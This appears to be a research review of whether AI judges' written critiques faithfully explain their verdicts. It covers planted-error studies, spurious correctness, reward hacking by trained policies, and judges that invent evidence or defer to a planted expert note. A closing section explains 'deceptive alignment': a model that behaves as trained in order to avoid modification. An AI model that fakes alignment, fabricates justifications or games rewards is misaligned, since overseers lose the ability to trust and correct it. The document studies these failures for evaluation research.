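If a critique and its verdict really conflict, the judge cannot have reached the verdict by drawing the conclusion that the critique supports. This is one of the few facts about causal faithfulness that a reader can establish from the text alone. The reader first has to rule out that they misread the critique or that the judge weighs the criteria differently than they do. For example, a judge that praises B for clarity and completeness but chooses A may give more weight to correctness.

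A mismatch doesn't show what determined the verdict. It could have been a feature of the responses, a random choice between close options, or an error in writing the letter. A pattern across many mismatches can help identify the cause. If most of the mismatched verdicts favour the response shown first, for example, an experimenter can swap the order and see whether the verdicts change.

Changing the verdict to fit the text also isn't a safe way to repair a mismatch. Li and colleagues tried this with answers. When an answer disagreed with its chain of thought, they regenerated it to match. On MT-Consistency, 56% of these interventions did harm and only 13% corrected an error. They think this happened because the chains also contained the wrong answer the user had suggested, and the regenerated answer often picked it up.

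A verdict can match the critique even if the judge didn't use it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. To measure sufficiency, they delete the answer from a chain of reasoning and have a second model answer from the rest, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both answers are the same. To measure causal importance, they truncate the chain at each token, measure how far the probability of the final answer is from its probability after the full chain, and average the differences.

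Reasoning can be sufficient without being causally important. For example, a model might write out a complete derivation of an answer it would have given anyway. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks and rewarded only correct answers, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer.

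Inferring a hidden verdict from a critique resembles the sufficiency test and has the same limitation. The layout-biased notebook judge would pass every time because it always chooses the response its critique favours, but a reader would still not know that layout decided its verdicts.

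## Do critiques describe errors that are really in the response?

A critique can support its verdict and still be wrong about the response, as when the notebook judge writes that A forgot the discount. Comparing the critique with the response is enough to catch the error.

Critiques can fail this comparison in four ways. The table gives an example of each for response A, whose only error is calculating 12 × 3.40 as 38.80.

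| Failure | Critique of A | How researchers count it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented error | "A forgets the discount." | The share of claims that are false, or how often a judge reports errors in responses that have none |
| Trivial complaint | "A has no heading." | Human ratings of whether a critique contains a nitpick |
| Missed error | "A takes off the 15% correctly." | The share of known errors that the critique doesn't name |
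| Generic charge | "A is inaccurate." | The share of claims that cite no figure, quotation or passage |

The generic charge happens to be true of A, but a reader can't tell whether the judge found the multiplication error or guessed.

### Counting against a list of errors

To count missed errors, researchers need to know which errors a response contains. They can plant the errors themselves, or they can rely on a critique that a person wrote. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) takes the second approach and has a model match the points in a judge's critique with those in human critiques:

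- precision = matched points / points in the judge's critique
- recall = matched points / points in the human critiques

Suppose the human critique of A mentions only the multiplication error. If the judge writes "A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong and forgets the discount", one of its two points matches, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. If it writes "A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong and has no heading", the scores are the same, although the point about the heading is true and the one about the discount was false. Low precision can therefore mean that the judge invented errors or that the person left out true points.

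A criticism that matches nothing in the reference list may well be valid. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which describes a system that criticises scientific papers, examined 100 of the system's unmatched points. Of these, 67 were valid and 13 were wrong, for example because they cited statistics that weren't in the paper being criticised. Among the 67 valid points, 40 were too specific to count as a match, and 27 were plausible concerns that the list left out. The researchers were classifying their own system's output, so they may have been generous.

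*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a list of key points and labels each one as matched, missing or incorrect. Precision is the number of matched points divided by the total number of matched and incorrect points. If the list for response A contains only the multiplication, both of the critiques above have a precision of 1. The invented claim about the discount doesn't lower precision because the discount isn't on the list.

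Researchers can avoid reference lists by asking a model to check each claim directly, but the checker may be too lenient. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three AI judges rated whether explanations of denied requests gave correct reasons. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. The ratings barely predicted whether an explanation's advice would have got the request allowed (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5). Some of the high ratings were probably deserved, since a true reason may not be enough to fix a request. But the ratings were no better at predicting the explanations' fidelity.

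### What an invented error suggests about the verdict

When a critique describes an error that isn't in the response, this seems to be a sign that the verdict came first. A judge that already prefers response B has to give a criticism of response A, and may invent one if it finds none.

The judge may also have misread the response, for example by overlooking the discount in A's single line of text, and then reasoned faithfully from the misreading. Such misreadings seem to be common. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) examined 100 false error reports from each of several models that were looking for factual inconsistencies. One of the two most common causes was failing to recognise a fact that followed directly from the text.

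A judge can also have good evidence of an error but invent its cause. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave models simulation programs with planted defects, such as a flipped sign. Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed the flipped sign but detected its effect on the numbers, which it then attributed to correct code. The model probably reached its verdict that the program was faulty before it identified a cause, but it had good evidence for that verdict.

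To help separate these cases, an experimenter could take pairs where the invented error is the only fault the critique mentions, correct that sentence in the critique, and let the judge continue from there. The verdict should often change if the false claim was responsible for it. If the judge nearly always gives the same verdict and cites a new fault, the claim probably just justified a verdict that had another cause.

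### Planted bugs and OpenAI's critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an early OpenAI study of critiques, measured several of these failures separately. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

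Without knowing who or what had written each critique, contractors then rated it from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick, or contained a fake problem. They agreed most about whether a critique had caught the planted bug, which is a reason to plant errors.

A critique can identify a real error and also make a trivial complaint. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that another folder whose name began the same way would pass the check. It also objected that the program opened files only for reading. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated how serious the other issues it raised were.

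CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But the models' critiques also contained far more nitpicks and fake problems than the human ones. CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer of these than ChatGPT's.

Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any given bug. The researchers could adjust this balance with a search over 28 candidate critiques, which chose the one with the highest value of:

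- critique score = reward model's rating + k × number of code passages commented on

Raising k produces longer critiques, which miss fewer real errors but contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between missed and invented errors would produce the best training data. The number of real errors a judge finds is therefore a poor measure of its critiques unless we also know how many it invents.

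Contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nitpicks and fake problems, though still more than critiques people wrote without CriticGPT.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the response with the critique, and in 24% of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses. This comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only responses it had flagged. In the other three-quarters or so of flagged responses, the problem didn't substantially lower the rating; it may have been invented, trivial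 or unconvincing.

Critiques made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy on harder code. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem passed its tests, and they couldn't run the code. McAleese and colleagues had sampled many solutions to find ones that passed, and they suspect that a single critique involved too little computation to find the bugs in those that failed.

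### Planted factual errors in KUDGE

Judges of that period were much worse at naming factual errors in prose. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced KUDGE, a test of AI judges in Korean and English. For one experiment, an annotator planted false information in highly rated responses, and the researchers kept the 54 in which three reviewers all recognised the error. Two leading judges of the time then wrote feedback on each response. The researchers read the feedback and counted how often it identified the error.

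| Size of the change | Responses | GPT-4o identified it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 54 | 9 | 9 |

The judges did better when they compared the altered response with the original. GPT-4o identified the planted error in 26 pairs and Claude in 32. But GPT-4o also gave fabricated reasons for its choice in 13 pairs, and Claude in 16. Son and colleagues don't report how often the judges fabricated reasons about single responses, so we can't tell whether comparing responses made fabrication more common. It plausibly did, because the judges had to name a winner even when they saw no difference.

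The judges also chose correctly more often than they identified the planted error. GPT-4o chose the original in 36 of the 54 pairs, so it made at least 10 correct choices without identifying the error. Claude chose the original in 37, so it made at least 5 such choices.

### Error rates in newer models

Berman and colleagues compared an older model with a recent one. They took 32 programs that simulate physical processes, such as heat flow, and made a defective version of each that still ran. A model first judged from the code whether the physics was valid, then could take up to six actions, such as running a diagnostic, before giving a final verdict. When it correctly called a defective program invalid, another AI model checked the justification.

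| Model | Justifications with a false claim about the code (%) | Justifications that missed every planted defect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high thinking | 21 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, low thinking | 4.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high thinking | 3.2 | 0 |

All the verdicts behind this table are correct, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed these failures. The newer model produced far fewer false claims, but the programs were short textbook examples, and the figures depend on the model that checked the justifications.

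In a separate task, Berman and colleagues gave eight open-weight models four descriptions of a physical system: code, equations, prose and numerical output. The models reported a disagreement in 47% of cases where all four descriptions agreed. When the researchers corrupted one description, the rate rose to between 63% and 88%, depending on the type of corruption. A model that often raises false alarms will sometimes flag a real error by chance, so its detection rate is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate.

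Some models probably raise false alarms much more often than others. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 7 of 15 correct database queries as defective, while o3-mini flagged none. With only 15 queries, the differences between models were not statistically significant.

### Flaws in reward models' rationales

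None of these models was a trained generative reward model, but Sun and colleagues counted flaws in the rationales of such models before and after DECERT training. Non sequiturs, where a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given, fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Generic claims about correctness without concrete evidence fell only from 35.0% to 25.1% and remained the most common flaw. Some improvement was to be expected, because DECERT selects training examples using scores that penalise unsupported claims and bad inferences.

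One of those scores, soundness, is meant to detect invented errors. It measures whether the cited evidence supports each claim and whether the claim follows from earlier ones, and no claim can score higher than the weakest claim it depends on. The rationale that endorsed the wrong travel time for light scored 0.232, while the one that identified the mistake scored 0.944. When Sun and colleagues replaced the evidence in rationales with made-up details, soundness dropped noticeably in 90.5% of cases.

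Missed errors were harder to catch. For each pair of responses, an AI model lists up to six important issues without seeing the rationale, and a coverage score measures how many of them the rationale addresses. When the researchers deleted passages that supported the verdict, coverage dropped noticeably in only 64.1% of cases. The list of issues is also unreliable, and a rationale loses no coverage for missing an error that isn't on it. GPT-4o-mini, the model that Sun and colleagues used, had a recall of only 0.293 on 500 examples with human annotations.

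### Changing an error to see whether the critique follows

Sun and colleagues also tested whether rationales change when the responses they describe change. In each of 1,000 pairs, they made a small edit to one response that changed an important issue, then had the judge write a new rationale. For example, if an experimenter corrected A's product in the notebook pair to 40.80 and its total to 34.68, a judge that read A carefully should stop saying that A multiplies wrongly.

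The researchers counted how often the rationale's assessment of the edited issue changed and how often the rationale repeated a claim that the edit had made false.

| Judge | Updated the assessment (%) | Repeated the old claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before DECERT | 64.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after DECERT | 88.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, before DECERT | 87.2 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, after DECERT | 93.4 | 7.3 |

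The two rates for Qwen before training add up to more than 100%, so some of its rationales apparently counted toward both. For example, a rationale might describe A's product as now right but still describe its total as wrong.

This test is more informative than counting false claims about unedited responses, because a claim can be true by luck. Suppose the worse response in a set of maths problems usually contains a calculation error. A judge whose critiques always attribute a calculation error to the rejected response would make few false claims, even if it never checked the calculations. Once an experimenter corrects the error, the same claim becomes false. If the judge still makes it, the claim didn't depend on whether the error was there.

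However, the test checks whether the rationale matches the response, not whether it explains the verdict. A judge that chooses by layout could pass by no longer criticizing the multiplication, citing another real fault in A, and choosing B again. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

### Invented evidence in judges with tools

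Some judges can run code, query databases and inspect files, which should make it easier to avoid false claims. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges would stick to their own observations when the prompt suggested a verdict. Each judge evaluated an AI agent's work, such as reorganising files or fixing software, then evaluated the same work again with a sentence added to the prompt saying that an expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

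Across five datasets, the false note overturned 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The rates for two open-weight judges fell in between. To find out how the note caused these reversals, Brown and colleagues had three AI models compare each run that ended in one with the same judge's run without the note. They labelled a reversal as hallucination if the judge asserted facts that its own observations didn't support or invented a requirement that wasn't in the task.

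In one such case, an agent had to sort nine files into folders by size. The judge checked and found all nine in the right place. After reading that an expert had decided the agent failed, the judge claimed that the agent had worked in a backup folder instead of the real one, even though a command the judge had just run showed that the agent's folder was the one under evaluation. In another case, the task required three distinct, non-empty macros for a text editor, and the judge marked the agent down because two of them weren't "meaningful".

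The models attributed as many as 33% of harmful reversals to hallucination when the judge had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and 11% to 19% when it judged open-ended qualities such as robustness. These figures are probably too high. Three people independently classified 97 of the reversals on task completion. The majority label was hallucination for only 9 of them (9%), whereas the models had chosen that label for 26. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the models' figures as an upper bound.

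In 73% of those 97 cases, people concluded that the judge had gathered the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, but then deferred to the note. Sometimes a judge wrote that it had done this. For example, one confirmed that an agent had correctly transferred all 200 customer records, then wrote that it deferred to the expert.

In other cases, the judge treated a trivial complaint as decisive. In one, an agent answered a question about films and named a Wikipedia page in a footnote without including the link. The judge accepted the footnote in all three runs without the note, but failed the answer in all three runs with it, citing the missing link as a main reason. The link was missing, so checking the critique for invented errors would not have flagged that complaint.

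In this experiment, a suggested verdict came before the judge's reasons and changed the outcome, yet people found invented support in only 9% of the reversals they checked. Finding no invented errors in a critique is therefore weak evidence that its reasons produced the verdict.

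## What happens when a judge is right for the wrong reasons?

A critique can contain no invented errors and still miss the reason one response is better. The notebook judge might correctly choose response B but write only that B sets out its steps in a list. A developer who checks only the verdict would count this as a success. Researchers have good evidence that such successes are common, but weaker evidence that they harm the policies trained with these judges.

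### Why outcome-only training leaves the reasons free

In outcome-only training, the reward depends only on the verdict. The developers of *Reward Reasoning Model*, for instance, gave their judge +1 when it chose the correct response and −1 when it didn't. Sun and colleagues spell out what such a reward measures. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then:

- expected reward = average over the training pairs of p(right verdict | pair)

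This probability covers every rationale the judge might write, so the reward doesn't depend on which ones it writes. Suppose two judges each choose B in 90% of runs on the notebook pair, but one always cites A's multiplication error and the other always cites B's list. Both have an expected reward of 0.9.

The same is true of each training step. Suppose a developer trains the judge with GRPO, and five of its eight judgments of the pair correctly choose B. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about 0.77. The algorithm applies this advantage to every token in the judgment, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* explains. A correct judgment that praises the list is therefore reinforced as strongly as one that finds the wrong product.

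Outcome-only training can still improve the reasons indirectly when the verdict depends on them. If working out 12 × 3.40 makes the judge more likely to choose B, judgments that include the calculation will earn rewards more often. Rewarding the verdict puts little pressure on the reasons in tasks where the judge can be right just as often without writing anything. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares a judge that reasons with one trained on the same data to give verdicts without reasoning. On RewardBench's Reasoning pairs, the 32B model that reasoned was right 98.3% of the time and the one that didn't was right 90.9% of the time. On Chat Hard, the model without reasoning did better, by 85.1% to 81.1%.

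Guessing makes it easier for a judge to be right for the wrong reasons. A judge that picks between two responses at random is right half the time, whereas a random answer to an open maths problem is almost always wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that models very rarely reached right answers to maths problems through invalid solutions. But on pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences, flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a 7B version of RM-R1, a generative reward model. The paper identified flawed critiques by comparing them with human ones.

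### Counting the human reasons a judge finds

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduces a more detailed measure called rationale consistency. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the experts' comments on each pair into separate points, leaving out vague remarks and duplicates. They kept only pairs with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. A second model compares the judge's list with the human one and scores each human reason from 0, if the judge missed it or mentioned it only vaguely, to 1, if the judge fully expressed it. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit several times. For each pair:

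- rationale consistency = highest total score from one-to-one matching / number of human reasons

The final score is the average over all pairs. It measures recall, so a reason that no human gave can lower a judge's score only by taking up one of the five places.

In one example, a user asked for ads for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and set a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred Response B, and the researchers' list contains four points:

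- Response A never names Tips.
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads.
- Response A exceeds 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The OpenAI models o3-mini and o3 both chose B. The smaller model, o3-mini, wrote that B describes its ads as under 100 characters, that its emoji add appeal, and that it labels each option clearly. None of these reasons is on the human list, so o3-mini scored 0 out of 4. The larger model pointed out that A breaks the limit and never names Tips, and that B omits the "in advance" wording. It missed only the hashtags and scored 3 out of 4.

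The example also shows that the reference reasons involve some interpretation. A's ads exceed 100 characters only if you count the hashtags. The fourth point is a criticism of the winning response, so a judge that gave only the reasons for its verdict could score at most 3 out of 4.

Many of the 19 models the researchers tested had similar accuracy but very different rationale consistency. For instance, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Switching between two grading models barely changed the scores (R² = 0.983). The models' rankings were also similar on 207 pairs of creative writing that other people had annotated, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

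To interpret a score of 0.4, we would need to know how well one expert's reasons match another's. The score doesn't mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are bad, and a published example suggests that people would also score well below 1. In the example, a user claimed that a British minister had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The reference list contains three objections to the worse response: it makes an unsupported claim, doesn't refute the user's premise, and digresses about metaphors. One of the three experts mentioned only the unsupported claim, and another mentioned that and the digression. They would score 1/3 and 2/3, even though the list draws on their own comments.

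The measure also favours judges that write criticism, because the researchers told GPT-5 to keep only points about problems. In another example, the human list said that the worse response lacked a section on a game character's unique abilities. A judge received no credit for writing that the better response included all the required sections.

That judge had been through outcome-only training, which lowered rationale consistency from 0.251 to 0.211 on the HelpSteer3 pairs and from 0.239 to 0.168 on the creative writing. The training also raised the share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other, from 17.8% to 62.0%. Some of the fall in rationale consistency may therefore reflect a switch from criticism to praise.

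The researchers suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. Another possibility is that it stopped writing comparisons because they earned no extra reward. Counting types of reasons can't distinguish these explanations, because the counts don't show when the judge chose the winner.

### Spurious correctness

*R-Align* uses a simpler test. For each right verdict, a grading model checks whether the judge's rationale identifies the decisive difference given in a reference judgment. If it doesn't, the verdict counts as spurious correctness. In the paper's example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. Response A offers comfort and some tips in a bulleted list, while Response B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly chooses A, but only because bullets are easy to scan, whereas the reason given in the reference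 judgment is A's empathy.

The paper defines two measures:

- spurious correctness = right verdicts with mismatched reasons / all right verdicts
- fidelity score = right verdicts with matching reasons / all pairs

The fidelity score is therefore accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). RRM-32B, the larger judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, was right on 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, and 59.0% of those correct verdicts were spurious. Its fidelity score is 0.747 × 0.410, or 30.6%. The table gives this calculation for several judges.

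| Judge | Accuracy | Right verdicts that were spurious | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled 32B | 73.2 | 50.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| RM-R1, Qwen 32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |

On 1,000 pairs, RRM-32B would get only about six more verdicts right than Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model. But it would give matching reasons for 306 of its right verdicts, compared with 445 for Qwen3-14B.

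Outcome-only training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed at 72.9% and spurious correctness fell from 45.8% to 44.6%.

The grader also rejects rationales for being vague, so "spurious" doesn't necessarily mean that a judge used a shortcut or got lucky. The grader's instructions give "A is more detailed than B" as an example of an inadequate reason. A judge might choose correctly because it noticed the decisive error, but describe that error too vaguely to pass.

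The rate also depends on how researchers choose the references and define a match. *R-Align* reports that 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 were spurious, while *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports 26.1%. Comparisons between judges in the same study are more informative than either absolute figure.

### Two judges, two policies

*R-Align* used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as judges to train copies of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received +1 if its response won and −1 if it didn't, and it also received −1 if its response was much longer than the other one. All other settings were the same.

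The reward rose steadily with both judges, but only one of the policies improved. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average score on tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B, the average fell sharply during training. This is a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy learns to earn higher rewards from the judge without giving better responses.

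The researchers suggest that spurious correctness contributed to this result because RRM-32B often bases its verdicts on unreliable cues, which the policy learns to exploit. However, the policy learns only from the verdicts, so poor reasons can't harm it directly. The policy's training depends on the feature of the responses that influences the verdict, which may differ from the feature the judge writes about.

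Suppose one version of the notebook judge picks the response with the right total, and another picks the response with the neater layout. If the response with the right total always has the neater layout in the benchmark, both judges are always right, though the second is right for the wrong reason.

| What moves the verdict | What the rationale cites | Spurious correctness | What the policy learns |
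|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Arithmetic | 0% | To write neat lists |
| Arithmetic | Layout | 100% | To get the sums right |

The judge with the perfect score trains the worse policy. We can conclude from RRM-32B's rationales that it relies on superficial cues only if those rationales disclose what moved its verdicts. *R-Align* doesn't test whether they do, which is the disclosure part of causal faithfulness. They may well do so in part, since a judge that responds to formatting may also tend to write about it. Researchers could check by changing only the formatting of responses and comparing how often the two judges change their verdicts.

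RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in much more than their rationales. RRM-32B is more than twice as large, and its developers built it from a DeepSeek-R1-distilled model and trained it on about 420,000 preference pairs. Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark study that trained policies with a range of reward models, found that even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve a policy that had a different base model. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts didn't match the policy's.

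The starting model may affect the rationales too. The two versions of RM-R1 in the table above differ by almost 18 points in spurious correctness, and the one built from a DeepSeek-distilled model has the higher rate. RRM-32B's starting model could therefore have caused both its poor rationales and its poor results as a trainer. RRM judges also don't always damage policies. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports that training with one improved a policy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, without using the correct answers.

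*R-Align* also compares a wider set of judges. On HelpSteer3, a judge's fidelity score, which measures the quality of its reasons, had a correlation of 0.947 with the average score of the policy trained with that judge, compared with only 0.366 for accuracy. The size of this gap depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores of the other six judges are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Six judges built from two base models are also too few to separate the two measures reliably.

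Comparing judges that share a base model removes some of these confounding differences. The outcome-only version of Qwen3-14B had more spurious correctness than the original on all three of the paper's datasets, yet its policy scored slightly higher (59.4 compared with 59.1). The outcome-only version of Qwen3-8B had slightly less spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, and its policy scored slightly lower (57.6 compared with 58.1). These differences are small enough to be noise, but they do not support the claim that spurious correctness degrades policies. Both *R-Align* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* report better policies from judges trained on their rationales, though that training could also have improved the verdicts.

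### References written to fit the verdict

In the *R-Align* benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference judgments, graded whether other models' rationales matched them, and was also one of the models tested. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three datasets, at 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%. GPT-5-thinking was next lowest on each, at 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%. Gemini probably benefited from being compared with its own reasons. This casts doubt on its lead, but it matters less for the gap between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, since neither is a Gemini model.

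For two of the datasets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, Gemini was given the right verdict and told to write a reference explaining why the winning response was better. If it found no important difference, it was to justify the verdict by minor factors such as tone or formatting. These references are therefore post-hoc rationalizations by design. They may still be good reasons, but they may not be the ones that led people to prefer the response. This is a particular concern for PPE-Preference, where even the most accurate model matched the human choice only 69.8% of the time. Many of those choices may have been matters of taste or close calls with no single decisive reason.

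The HelpSteer3 references have a better basis, because Gemini wrote them by combining the comments of several human experts. But when the experts disagreed, Gemini was told to prioritise objective errors over tone and style. A judge could therefore give the same reason as one of the experts and still count as spurious.

To validate Gemini's grading, people judged whether the rationales for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 matched the references. Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.904 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). This is evidence that Gemini can recognise a match, but it doesn't test whether the references were right or complete.

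The researchers acknowledge that a preference can have several valid justifications. They reply that advanced models rarely fail the test, so the reasons must be fairly objective. GPT-5-thinking's results lend this some support, because it usually found the differences that Gemini had named, even though a different company built it. That is evidence that those differences exist and are important, but not that they influenced GPT-5-thinking's verdicts.

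The same gap affects rationale consistency. If emoji and clear labels really did lead o3-mini to choose the Tips ads in Response B, its rationale accurately described a poor decision, but it scored 0 out of 4. If o3 had also chosen B for its labels, and then found three better reasons when it had to write a list, it would still have scored 3 out of 4.

### Why "deceptive alignment" is the wrong name

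*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures a failure it calls "deceptive alignment", in which a reward model predicts the right label for the wrong reasons. The version published in July 2026 keeps the term. "Deceptive alignment" already had a different and much more specific meaning, though the name has some intuitive appeal here because such a judge looks better aligned with people than it is.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) discusses trained models that pursue objectives of their own. It calls a model deceptively aligned if the model's objective differs from the one it is being trained for, but it acts as if it shared the training objective so that training won't change it. The paper gives the example of a robot whose objective is to reach corner B of a grid, while its training rewards it for reaching corner A. The robot will run five times,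 and its developers can modify it after each of the first two runs but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change its objective, and it will reach B only once. It can reach B three times by going to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest.

The paper proposes three conditions for this behaviour:

- The model has an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
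- It understands that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

Rationale consistency tests none of these. A judge that chooses a response for its emoji needs no long-term objective or knowledge of its training. It has learned a shortcut that often gives the right verdict, and it would probably keep using it after training ended. "Spurious correctness" is a better name because it implies nothing about the judge's motives.

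*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also cites Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) for the term, but Carlsmith chose not to use it. He warned that it often leads people to confuse four kinds of deceptive AI. These range from models that pretend to be more aligned than they are to models that perform well in training specifically to protect their goals and gain power later. Even the broadest kind involves intentional misrepresentation, and a mismatch between a judge's reasons and a human's is not evidence of that.

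The name could mislead people about what a good score rules out. The researchers write that their training method escapes "the deceptive alignment trap", citing a rise in rationale consistency as evidence. But a judge that was deceptively aligned in the original sense would have an incentive to give the reasons its trainers wanted. If it were capable enough, it could match every human reason and score 1.0.

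## Can training or procedure tie the verdict to its stated reasons?

Training that rewards only the verdict doesn't constrain the judge's reasons, so several research groups have tried rewarding the reasons too. Others have changed the procedure so that the judge must work out its verdict from what it has already written.

### Rewarding the reasons people gave

The researchers behind *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* trained judges on HelpSteer3 with a reward that builds on their test of rationale consistency. As in the test, the judge lists its reasons in order of importance before its verdict, and a second model matches them with the experts' reasons. The reward combines the match with the verdict:

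- reward = average precision × verdict correctness (1 or 0)
- average precision = sum of the precision at each rank that holds a matched reason / number of human reasons

Suppose the human list has four points, as it did for the Tips ads, and three of the judge's five reasons match. If the matches come first, second and fourth, the precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average precision is 2.75/4, or 0.69. If the same three reasons come last, the average precision is 0.36. A judge that chooses the wrong response scores 0.

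An extra reason at the end of the list can raise this score but normally can't lower it, and the researchers didn't limit the list's length during training. A judge might therefore raise its score by adding guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* avoids recall, which also doesn't penalize extra reasons, because it tended to cause reward hacking. Its judge gets 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus λ of up to 1 if the F1 between its main points and those of a human critique is above 0.5. A wrong verdict gets 0 and an unreadable one gets −1.

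*R-Align* uses a stricter rule. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and a grading model finds that its rationale captures the decisive difference identified in a reference judgment, and 0 otherwise. The training data combine HelpSteer3 with other preference pairs, including maths and code. Gemini-3-Pro wrote all the reference judgments, and a cheaper model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the rationales during training.

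The table applies these rules to the notebook pair, assuming that the expert's only reason was A's multiplication error.

| Rationale | Verdict | Outcome only | Average precision × verdict | Both must pass | Bonus for human reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong." | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| "B sets out its steps in a list. A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong." | B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 + λ |
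| "B sets out its steps in a list." | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong." | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

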